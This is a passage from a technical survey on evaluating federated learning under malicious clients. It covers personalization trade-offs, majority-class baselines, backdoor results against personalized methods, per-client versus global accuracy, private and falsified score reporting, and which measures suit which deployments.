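Ditto's results depend on clients choosing $\lambda$ well. On Fashion-MNIST with 50% attackers, Ditto reached 87.3% at $\lambda=0.1$, 74.0% at $\lambda=1$ and 60.6% at $\lambda=2$. Without attackers, $\lambda=1$ did better than $\lambda=0.1$ (94.6% compared with 92.9%). Li and colleagues let each client choose from three values by testing on a small part of its own data. They also assumed that clients know whether the attack is strong, which real clients may not, and gave them smaller values to choose from if it is. On FEMNIST with 20% attackers, the best single $\lambda$ for the honest clients gave 65.0% instead of 61.3%, so better tuning would have turned the small loss against local training into a gain of 3 points.

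Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, study how the best degree of collaboration depends on the data and the attackers. They mix the losses directly. Client $k$ minimizes

$$(1-\lambda)\,F_k(v_k)+\lambda\,\bar F(v_k),$$

where $\bar F$ is the honest clients' average loss. In this version $\lambda$ runs from 0, training alone, to 1, full collaboration. The client can't compute $\bar F$ exactly because it doesn't know who is honest, so it relies on a robust aggregation rule.

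When the task is to estimate a mean, they derive an upper bound on the client's error and find the $\lambda$ that minimizes it. With many honest clients, this is approximately

$$\lambda^*=\frac{V}{(1+\kappa)V+d^2+\kappa\Delta^2}.$$

Here $V$ is the error variance of the client's own estimate, $d^2$ is the squared distance between the client's true mean and the honest average, and $\Delta^2$ is the average of that squared distance over honest clients. The error of the aggregation rule is measured by $\kappa$, which Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues set to $f/(n-2f)$ for a good rule with $f$ malicious clients among $n$.

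Suppose there are 200 clients and $V=d^2=\Delta^2=1$. The best $\lambda$ is 0.50 with no malicious clients, 0.41 with 30, 0.29 with 60 and 0.09 with 90. Clients should also collaborate less when they have more data. If each client has ten times as many examples, $V$ falls to 0.1, and the best $\lambda$ is only 0.09 even with no malicious clients. An unusual client should collaborate less too. With $V=1$ and 30 malicious clients, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.10 for a client with $d^2=9$, compared with 0.41 for one with $d^2=1$.

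For classification with two classes, they get a rougher formula that leaves out constants and logarithms:

$$\lambda^*\approx\frac{\sqrt{P/m}-\Phi}{(f/n)\,G^2},$$

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. $P$ measures how flexible the type of model is, $m$ is the number of examples per client, and $\Phi$ measures how much the client's data distribution differs from the honest average. $G^2$ limits the differences between honest gradients, as in the earlier guarantees.

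The numerator compares two risks. The first is that a flexible model trained on few examples may fit them too closely. Other clients' data reduce that risk but introduce the second, which is that they pull the model towards a different distribution. If the second risk is larger, the client should train alone even when everyone is honest. If it is smaller, the client should collaborate, but less as the malicious share $f/n$ or the heterogeneity $G^2$ rises. For example, with $P=100$, $\Phi=0.1$ and $G^2=1$, a client with 2,500 examples should choose $\lambda=0.5$ when 20% of clients are malicious and 0.25 when 40% are. A client with 10,000 examples should train alone. Since the formula omits constants, these numbers show only the direction of each effect.

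Experiments with 20 clients fit this pattern. On MNIST, when clients had little data and three or six were malicious, accuracy was highest at a $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1. With nine malicious clients, full collaboration fell below 50% accuracy despite a strong defence. In simulated mean estimation with 150 malicious clients out of 600, the best $\lambda$ halved the error compared with training alone.

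Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues chose the best $\lambda$ in hindsight, so a client that has to estimate it from a few examples will probably benefit less. They also tested every model on the mix of classes that the client had trained on, which favours training alone when that mix is very uneven.

### When a client's task is easy

If 90% of a client's examples belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class is 90% accurate on that client's data. Such a model needs no federation and hardly any training, and no attacker can affect it. Accuracy of 90% on such a client's data is therefore not evidence of learning.

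The majority-class baseline is the share of a client's test examples that belong to its most common class, which the client should determine from its training data. Suppose that a client has 100 test examples, 90 from class A and 10 from class B:

| Model | Correct on class A | Correct on class B | Accuracy | Mean per-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 50% |
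| Personalized | 89 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 92% | 64.4% |
| Shared | 80 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 88% | 84.4% |

The personalized model has the highest accuracy, but it is only 2 points above the baseline and misses most of class B. If B is a rare disease, the hospital may well prefer the shared model, even though its accuracy is below the baseline. Per-class counts are worth reporting because rare classes have few test examples, and with 3 correct out of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

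Label skew can raise a whole federation's personalized accuracy for this reason. In *DCInject*, Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026) trained personalized models on CIFAR-10 with several Dirichlet splits. Under one backdoor attack, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 77.4% at $\alpha=10$, where clients have similar class mixes, to 87.0% at $\alpha=0.1$. If each client's class proportions come from a Dirichlet distribution, its most common class makes up on average about 15% of its data at $\alpha=10$ and about two thirds at $\alpha=0.1$. The average lead over the majority-class baseline would then shrink from about 62 points to about 20, even though accuracy rises by about 10 points.

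Li and colleagues show how skew changes comparisons between methods. They used FEMNIST divided by writer and a version in which each client has only five of the 62 classes.

| Model | Divided by writer | Five classes per client |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 80.4% | 72.0% |
| Training alone | 62.8% | 91.5% |
| Ditto ($\lambda=0.1$) | 82.7% | 94.8% |

Local training gains almost 29 points, most likely because each model has only five characters to tell apart. Ditto's lead over the shared model grows from 2 to 23 points, but its lead over local training falls from 20 points to 3. The local baseline reveals that the task is easier, which a majority-class baseline would not, since it scores only 20% on five equally common classes. Fashion-MNIST clients in the earlier table also had five classes each, which helps explain why local training did so well there.

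### Data the client may meet later

Testing on a client's present mix of classes is appropriate if that mix will last. Li and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each client's data for testing, so the test examples come from the same classes, and often the same period, as the training examples. The mix may later change, for example if a hospital opens a new department or a phone's owner learns another language.

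If only the class mix changes, one can predict the new accuracy from the per-class scores. Let $R_{k,c}$ be the accuracy of client $k$'s model on class $c$, and $q_c$ the class's share of future examples. The expected accuracy is

$$\sum_c q_c\,R_{k,c}.$$

For the client with classes A and B, the personalized model is more accurate than the shared model as long as B makes up less than a sixth of future examples. If the two classes become equally common, the personalized model's accuracy falls to 64.4%, compared with 84.4% for the shared model. This calculation fails if the images within a class also change, or if the client has no test examples of a class.

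A more direct test is to train on older records and test on the newest ones. A client can also test its model on other clients' examples of classes it could plausibly encounter, and report the result separately from accuracy on its current data.

Clients that join later have no personalized model and have to start from the shared one, which can be inaccurate even when existing clients' personalized accuracy is high. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments on FEMNIST, 20% of the clients scaled up their updates and the server clipped updates that were too long. The shared model was 6.1% accurate, while the clients' personalized models averaged 67.2%. A federation that expects new members should therefore report the shared model's accuracy too.

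### Do personalized models resist backdoors?

Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) found in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* that whether personalization removes a backdoor depends on which parts of the model clients share. Personalization might remove a backdoor because honest clients adapt their models on data without the trigger. The researchers tested four triggers against six personalized methods on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. The one malicious client could change only its training data and took part in every tenth round.

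Methods that share the whole model, such as Ditto, gave no lasting protection. Even 50 passes of further training on a client's own data left the attack success rate (ASR) unchanged. Methods that keep part of the model private did much better. In FedRep, clients share the layers that turn an image into a list of features but keep the final classifier layer private. FedRep held the ASR below 20% for the strongest trigger and below 10% for the others. In FedBN, the private layers are those that rescale signals inside the network. On the larger of two networks, FedBN held the ASR below 20% on skewed data but gave no protection on i.i.d. data, where the clients' private layers become similar.

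Qin and colleagues found that FedRep's shared layers had learned to recognize the trigger, but the honest clients' private classifiers had not learned to connect it with the attacker's label. This suggested a simple defence, in which each client resets its classifier after training and retrains it on its own data. On the larger network, the reset reduced the ASR of the strongest trigger from 97.5% to 47.2% and raised accuracy from 78.1% to 81.1%. Retraining the classifier without resetting it had almost no effect.

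Later attacks succeeded despite private classifiers. In *BapFL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested FedPer, which divides the model the same way as FedRep. Their attackers controlled all of their local training, not only the data. The ASR reached 94.2% on MNIST, 80.9% on Fashion-MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10. An attack through data alone reached only 14.4% on MNIST, which agrees with Qin and colleagues' result. Resetting the classifiers lowered the new attack's ASR on MNIST only to 88.7%.

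Only two of the 50 clients in this experiment were malicious, but once the attack began, both took part in every round alongside three honest clients, so they sent 40% of the updates. With a single attacker, who sent 20%, the ASR was still 89.7% on MNIST and 53.5% on CIFAR-10. When the attackers took part only once in 16 rounds, the ASR fell sharply unless they also scaled up their updates.

Heterogeneity partly protected the honest clients. On MNIST, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% at $\alpha=3$ to 46.8% at $\alpha=0.1$, because the clients' classifiers differed more. Ye, Chen and colleagues report only averages, so the trigger may still have worked nearly every time on some clients.

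Lyu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Lurking in the shadows*, ran a broader test of ten personalized methods on four datasets. Ten of 100 clients were malicious, and the server picked ten clients at random in each round. They tested each honest client's personalized model on that client's test data with the trigger added. Their attack, PFedBA, had an average ASR of at least 82.7% in all 40 combinations of method and dataset, and changed ordinary accuracy very little in most of them. The ASR was 94.6% to 100% against Ditto and 93.3% to 100% against FedRep. When the server also used MultiKrum on Fashion-MNIST, the ASR against FedRep was still 91.9%.

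When the average ASR is this high, few clients can have a much lower one. For FedRep on CIFAR-10, the ASR averaged 99.4%, so at most 6% of honest clients can have had an ASR below 90%. Lyu and colleagues also report the baseline trigger rate from runs without an attack, which was 7.2% for FedRep on CIFAR-10. The rate was about 10% on Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, and about 1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100. One would expect those two rates if inputs that already belonged to the target class counted as successes. All of these baselines are far too low to explain the attack's results.

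Their older comparison attacks help explain the disagreement with Qin and colleagues. In the simplest one, the malicious clients just trained on poisoned data and sent their updates. Against FedRep, this attack had an ASR of 29.1% on Fashion-MNIST, 59.8% on CIFAR-10 and 84.9% on CIFAR-100. FedRep can therefore fail without a specially designed attack if enough clients are malicious.

Birhan and colleagues' 2026 results suggest the same for FedBN. With ten malicious clients out of 100, every attack they tested, including one that only adds a simple pattern to training images, had an ASR between 91.6% and 100% on four datasets. The next table compares the studies on CIFAR-10, all with $\alpha=0.5$.

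| Study | Method | Average malicious share of updates | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | FedRep | 1% | Below 20% |
| Qin and colleagues | FedBN | 1% | Below 20% (larger network) |
| Ye, Chen and colleagues | FedPer | 40% | 58.9% (new attack) |
| Lyu and colleagues | FedRep | 10% | 59.8% (simplest attack), 99.4% (PFedBA) |
| Birhan and colleagues | FedBN | 10% | 94.9% (simple pattern), 96.8% (new attack) |

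The studies also differ in their networks and triggers, so the share of malicious updates can't explain all of the difference in their results. Still, Qin and colleagues got their low ASRs against an attacker who sent one update in a hundred. Those ASRs are good evidence that private layers can stop a weak attack, but not that personalized models resist backdoors in general.

With few clients, repeated runs of the same experiment can give very different results. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* tested FedRep with one malicious client out of four. Over five runs, the honest clients' average attack success rate ranged from 14.1% to 100%, so someone who ran the experiment only once could have concluded either that FedRep stops the backdoor or that it does nothing. The mean was about 63%, compared with 94.9% for federated averaging. The paper attributes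 the lower mean to early stopping, which uses the model saved in an earlier round, and not to any protection from FedRep.

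## When to use global and when to use per-client evaluation

Evaluators have to test personalized models client by client, but with one shared model they have a choice. The argument for testing it on each client's data has three premises:

1. An evaluation should predict how well the model will work for the people who use it.
2. Each of those people uses the model on the kind of data that one client holds.
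3. The model's accuracy differs from client to client.

If all three premises are true, an average can't predict what a particular user will get. Anyone who prefers a global score has to reject one of the premises or show that per-client results are too hard to obtain.

### The case for a global score

Suppose a company releases one model to the public, and a new user has no history to test it on. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy for a randomly chosen user and $c$ a forecast of it. Then

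$$\mathbb{E}\big[(A-c)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\big(\mathbb{E}[A]-c\big)^2,$$

so the best single forecast is the mean, $c=\mathbb{E}[A]$. The company also needs an average to choose between two versions of the model. If it knows how much each kind of user will use the model, the average weighted by use gives the expected number of mistakes.

The forecast is more useful to a user when $\mathrm{Var}(A)$ is small. If the standard deviation between users is 2 points, the mean is close to what most of them will get. If it is 20 points, the mean is still the best forecast but is often far off.

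The average should also cover the kinds of users the model will serve. Huang and colleagues trained a digit classifier on clients with four kinds of images, including scanned handwriting and photographed house numbers. With federated averaging, mean accuracy over the four kinds was 58.1%. When they left each kind out of training in turn and tested the model on it, mean accuracy was 26.8%. An average over participants poorly predicts accuracy for new users whose data look different, so the company should test on held-out users.

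The mean accuracy across clients is also more precise than a single client's accuracy. With 300 clients, 20 test examples each and an accuracy of 80%, the mean has a standard error of about 0.5 points, compared with 9 points for one client. A single client would need 6,000 test examples to match that. The mean can therefore show that one defence is 2 points better than another, a difference too small to detect from any single client's result.

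Common scores also make large comparisons possible. Zhang and colleagues used accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) to compare attacks and defences in 2,040 settings. Results from different papers are harder to compare, even when the papers use the same scores, because their experimental setups differ. Dao and colleagues found that backdoor studies simulate label skew with Dirichlet parameters from 0.2 to 0.9. In some studies the attacker acts in a single round, in others at fixed intervals or continuously.

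Client-level results give researchers more freedom to choose a flattering measure after the experiment. If two defences are equally good and a researcher tests seven independent measures at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is $1-0.95^7$, or about 30%. Real measures are correlated, which lowers this chance but doesn't eliminate it. Researchers can avoid this problem by naming the main measure before the experiment. This applies to global scores too, since "global accuracy" can mean at least three different averages.

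### A phone keyboard, a group of hospitals and an intrusion detector

For a company deciding whether to release a phone keyboard model, the best measure is an average score over held-out users, weighted by expected use. Each person types only their own messages, which is a reason to evaluate per client. But most users never took part in training, a single phone has too little test data for a reliable score, and the company has only one release decision to make.

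Global average accuracy should not be the only measure of a keyboard model, because the model could be useless to a small language community without much effect on the average. Scoring groups of clients chosen in advance solves much of the problem of noisy per-client scores. If 500 speakers of a dialect have 20 independent test examples each, the standard error for the group is about 0.4 percentage points at 80% accuracy. A company can then see whether the model works for the dialect without needing a reliable score for any one speaker.

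The case for per-client evaluation is much stronger when the clients are ten hospitals. Their identities are known, they can set aside large test sets, and each decides whether to use the model. A hospital where the model is 60% accurate gains nothing from an average of 85% across the federation. The average may still be useful to a health ministry that funds the project and wants the fewest mistakes overall.

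However, the model serves patients, and patients within a hospital also differ. If the model is 95% accurate for adults, who make up 90% of a hospital's cases, and 45% accurate for children, the hospital's accuracy is 90%. Per-client evaluation then hides the poor result for children, just as a global score can hide a poor result for one hospital. Hospitals also need results for important patient groups.

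The premise that each user meets one client's data is false for a shared intrusion detector. In the experiment by Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues, each of the 15 clients had a test set with only one type of flood attack. But an attacker who floods one company can later flood another, and companies join mainly to be protected against attacks they have not yet seen.

FedProx, a method that keeps clients' models close to the shared one, had a mean F1 score of 0.856 across the clients. On WebDDoS, a flood aimed at web servers, it scored 0.02, so it missed nearly all of these attacks. That score comes from one company with 40 test examples, but all 15 companies are exposed if the detector misses the same flood elsewhere. Results for each attack type are therefore more useful here than results for each client. The two are the same in this experiment only because every client had a different attack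 type.

About half of each test set is attack traffic, which also makes it hard to predict how well a detector will work for users. A detector that catches 98% of attack connections and raises a false alarm on 2% of normal ones has an F1 score of 0.98 on such data. If one connection in 1,000 were an attack, only about 5% of the detector's alarms would be real. Neither averaging the clients' scores nor listing them would reveal this, so each company should also measure false alarms on its ordinary traffic.

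### Private data and missing reports

In a simulation, the researcher holds all the data and can test every client, but clients in a real federation have to report their own results. Even an accuracy figure can reveal private information. Suppose a hospital reports 45 correct answers out of 50, then adds one patient to its test set and reports 45 out of 51. The model was wrong about the new patient, so if there are only two possible diagnoses, anyone who can run the model on that patient's scan can work out the true one.

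Clients can protect their records by adding random noise to their scores. The usual standard is differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any published result. With the common setting $\varepsilon=1$, the limit is a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. Replacing one of $m$ test records changes accuracy by at most $1/m$, so Laplace noise with scale $1/(\varepsilon m)$ meets the standard.

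Sampling noise in a client's score has a standard deviation of only 0.14 points for a hospital with 1,000 test records, but 7 points for a phone with 20. Averaging over 10,000 phones reduces the standard deviation to 0.07 points. However, at least one phone's score will typically come out more than 40 points too low, which makes the reported minimum worthless.

By the simplest accounting, a hospital that reports after each of 250 rounds needs 250 times as much noise per report as one that reports once, for the same total protection. That noise would be about 35 points, so it is far better to report only once, on the final model.

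Many federations also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' numbers. The server can still learn how accuracy is distributed across clients. Each client can send its number of correct answers, its number of test examples, its accuracy and its squared accuracy. The sums give pooled accuracy, client-mean accuracy and the standard deviation. If the accuracy range is also divided into 20 equal bands, and each client sends a 1 for its own band and a 0 for the others, the server can locate any percentile to within 5 percentage points. The server can't tell which clients are in the lowest band, but a hospital that knows its own accuracy can tell whether it is one of them.

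Some clients won't report their accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 clients report a mean accuracy of 85%. With no information about the other 40, the mean across all 100 could be anywhere from 51% (if the model is always wrong for them) to 91% (if it is always right). That range is too pessimistic if the missing clients are a random sample, but more realistic if they stopped using the model because it worked badly. A group of hospitals can require its members to report, but a phone company can't expect every phone to be online.

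Testing also uses bandwidth. FLAD, the method that gives extra training to clients with low accuracy, sends the model to all 15 clients in every round so that they can test it. In Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues' experiment, it used 178 MB in total, compared with 90 MB for federated averaging. The extra traffic hardly matters for their 45 KB model, but it would matter for a language model of more than a gigabyte.

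### When clients lie about their results

A malicious client can send a false score as easily as a false update. Suppose 90 honest clients have a mean accuracy of 85%, and ten malicious ones report an accuracy of zero. The mean across all 100 clients' reports is then 76.5%, and the minimum is zero regardless of the honest clients' results.

Pooled accuracy is even easier to manipulate if clients report the size of their own test sets. If 99 honest clients each have 100 test examples and an accuracy of 85%, one client that falsely reports 10,000 examples and no correct answers lowers pooled accuracy to 42%.

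Percentiles can survive some false reports. Suppose the server receives $N$ reports, of which at most $b$ are false. Sort them from lowest to highest as $r_{(1)},\dots,r_{(N)}$, and let $a_{(j)}$ be the $j$-th lowest accuracy among the honest clients. Then, for every $j$ up to $N-b$,

$$r_{(j)}\ \le\ a_{(j)}\ \le\ r_{(j+b)}.$$

The left side holds because the $j$ lowest honest accuracies are all among the reports, so at least $j$ reports are no higher than $a_{(j)}$. The right side holds because at most $j-1$ honest reports and $b$ false ones can be lower than $a_{(j)}$, so the report in position $j+b$ can't be lower.

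In the next table, 90 honest clients report accuracies spread evenly between 70% and 100%, and ten other clients falsely report zero. The server is given the number of false reports but not which ones are false.

| Honest clients' result | True value | What the server can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest accuracy | 70.2% | 0% to 70.2% |
| 10th percentile | 72.8% | 0% to 72.8% |
| 20th percentile | 75.8% | 72.5% to 75.8% |
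| Median | 84.8% | 81.5% to 84.8% |

The median and the 20th percentile are still informative, but the server can't rule out that the ten zeros are honest and ten of the high scores are false. In general, the reports give a useful lower limit only for positions above the $b$-th.

The same reasoning can prove that the model harms someone. If 15 reports are below 50% and at most ten are false, at least five honest clients are below 50%. By reporting high scores, malicious clients can hide harm to a few clients but not to many.

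Bounding the honest clients' percentiles requires a credible limit for $b$. Khan and colleagues consider it impractical for an attacker to control 20% of the roughly 300,000 users in their Stack Overflow experiment, which would mean controlling 60,000 devices. If at most 1% of reports are false, the honest clients' 5th percentile lies roughly between the 5th and 6th percentiles of all reports. The 1% limit is less safe if an attacker can cheaply register fake phones.

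Suppose ten hospitals each report a model's accuracy on their own records, and at most one of them lies. The lowest accuracy among the honest hospitals is then either the lowest or the second-lowest reported. If those two figures are 20% and 78%, we can't tell from the reports alone whether the model is failing the hospital that reported 20% or that hospital is lying. An outside auditor could check by rerunning the model on that hospital's records.

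Discarding odd reports would be simpler, but it can exclude honest clients with rare data, just as defences that discard odd updates can. Suppose the model is 90% accurate for 80 honest clients and 20% accurate for ten honest clients with rare data, while ten malicious clients report 100%. The true mean for honest clients is 82.2%. If the server drops the ten lowest reports, it removes the clients that the model serves badly and keeps all the malicious reports. The mean then appears to be 91.1% and the minimum 90%.

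Something similar happened in Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues' experiment, which had no malicious clients. In one method, DAFL, clients send their models only if their local accuracy is above 75%, a threshold meant to keep out poor models. The only client that ever fell short was the one with WebDDoS, which had the least data of the 15 clients and missed about 15 rounds per run on average.

False reports do more damage when the server also uses them to guide training. Huang and colleagues warn that a client can mislead fair-training methods by misreporting its loss. FLAD might have the same weakness, since the server would keep selecting a malicious client for training if it always reported zero accuracy.

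A global score avoids these problems only if the server has its own test data. Dao and colleagues assume that the server has no clean data for protecting the model, because collecting them could compromise clients' privacy. If the server has no test data either, global accuracy also has to come from the clients' reports, and dishonest clients can distort it.

### What benchmarks report

Recent benchmarks of defences mostly report global scores. Zhang and colleagues define accuracy over all test examples and ASR over all poisoned ones. They also combine the two into a single score for a defence against attacks through data:

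$$\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without an attack}}+1-\mathrm{ASR}.$$

The ideal combined score is 2. The best defences scored about 1.8 on i.i.d. data and 1.6 with a Dirichlet split at $\alpha=0.5$. But a defence can reach 1.6 by keeping full accuracy with an ASR of 40%, or by losing 40% of its accuracy with an ASR of zero. The two models would fail in different ways, so separate scores for accuracy and ASR are more useful.

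Their main conclusion is that almost no defence is robust on non-i.i.d. data. On such data, FLTrust averaged about 80% accuracy against attacks on updates, while the next best defences averaged around 66%. FLTrust compares clients' updates with one that the server computes on its own data, which in this benchmark had the same distribution as the clients' data. The global scores are good evidence that the other defences fail on non-i.i.d. data, but weaker evidence that FLTrust works for every client, because a client whose data differ from the server's may lose influence in training and be missing from the test data.

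BackFed, a benchmark by Dao and colleagues, adds detection measures to accuracy and ASR, including the false-positive rate in rounds without malicious clients. The table gives BackFed's results on FEMNIST, the handwriting dataset divided by writer. RFLBAT is another defence that filters out suspicious updates.

| Defence | Honest updates rejected | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 0% | 74.8% |
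| FLDetector | 5% | 74.1% |
| RFLBAT | 7.7% | 70.7% |
| DeepSight | 25.6% | 73.7% |
| FLAME | 39.3% | 72.6% |

FLAME rejects about two in five honest updates but loses only 2.2 points of accuracy. That loss could be about 2 points for every writer or, if all writers have the same amount of data, 44 points for 5% of them and none for the rest. The rejection rate doesn't show how the loss is distributed either, since RFLBAT rejects far fewer updates and loses more accuracy. Measuring accuracy for each writer would show which writers lose accuracy and how much.

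Huang and colleagues' 2023 benchmark reports separate results for different kinds of data in its experiments on generalization and fairness, which have no attackers. In its attack experiments, it reports only test accuracy, the loss of accuracy and ASR, so readers cannot tell how unequal a method's results are under attack.

*Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues, 2026) follows the same pattern. It measures accuracy on clean test data, the backdoor's success rate, and the shares of honest and malicious updates that a defence accepts. Acceptance rates are an improvement, but one rate for all honest clients can't show whether a defence always rejects the same few. Other 2026 studies, including those by Naseer and colleagues and by Gwardys and colleagues, do measure performance for the worst-served client. These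 few papers can't establish how common per-client results have become since Khan and colleagues found them in only 4% of defence papers.

Khan and colleagues recommend reporting global and per-client results together. There is little reason not to do this for simulated benchmarks, because the researcher already has every client's data, the clients are artificial or come from public datasets, and no client can misreport its score. Recording one accuracy for each of 20 clients in 2,040 settings would produce 40,800 numbers, which fit easily in a data file.

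### Which measure for which deployment

The table lists measures of ordinary accuracy. If backdoors are a concern, evaluators should also report ASR and the baseline trigger rate for the same users, institutions or attack types.

| Deployment | Primary measure | Supplementary measures | Required baselines | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app with one shared model | Accuracy on held-out users, weighted by expected use | 10th percentile, compared with what chance alone would produce; accuracy for language and device groups | Current release; same training without the defence | The company makes one release decision, mostly for people who never took part in training |
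| Hospitals that share one model | Every hospital's accuracy, with a confidence interval | Results for each class and patient group; share of each hospital's updates accepted | Local training; undefended mean without attackers, on the same data | Each hospital decides for itself and usually has enough data to test the model |
| Personalized models | Each client's gain over local training | Share of clients that lose accuracy; shared model's accuracy for newcomers | Local training; shared model; majority class | High accuracy may only mean that a client's task is easy |
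| Shared intrusion detector | Detection rate for each attack type, at a fixed false-alarm rate | False alarms on each client's normal traffic; detection of types left out of training | Detector trained locally; undefended federated detector | Any client may face an attack that only another client has seen |
| Model for institutions that did not train it | Accuracy at each held-out institution | Mean over these institutions; results by equipment or region | Accuracy at participating institutions; the newcomer's existing method | Results for participants may be far too optimistic for new kinds of data |
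| Simulated benchmark of defences | Accuracy and ASR on a common test set | Data file with every honest client's accuracy and ASR; acceptance rates for clients with rare data | Runs with and without the defence and the attack, on the same split | Common scores allow comparison, and simulation removes the obstacles to client-level results |
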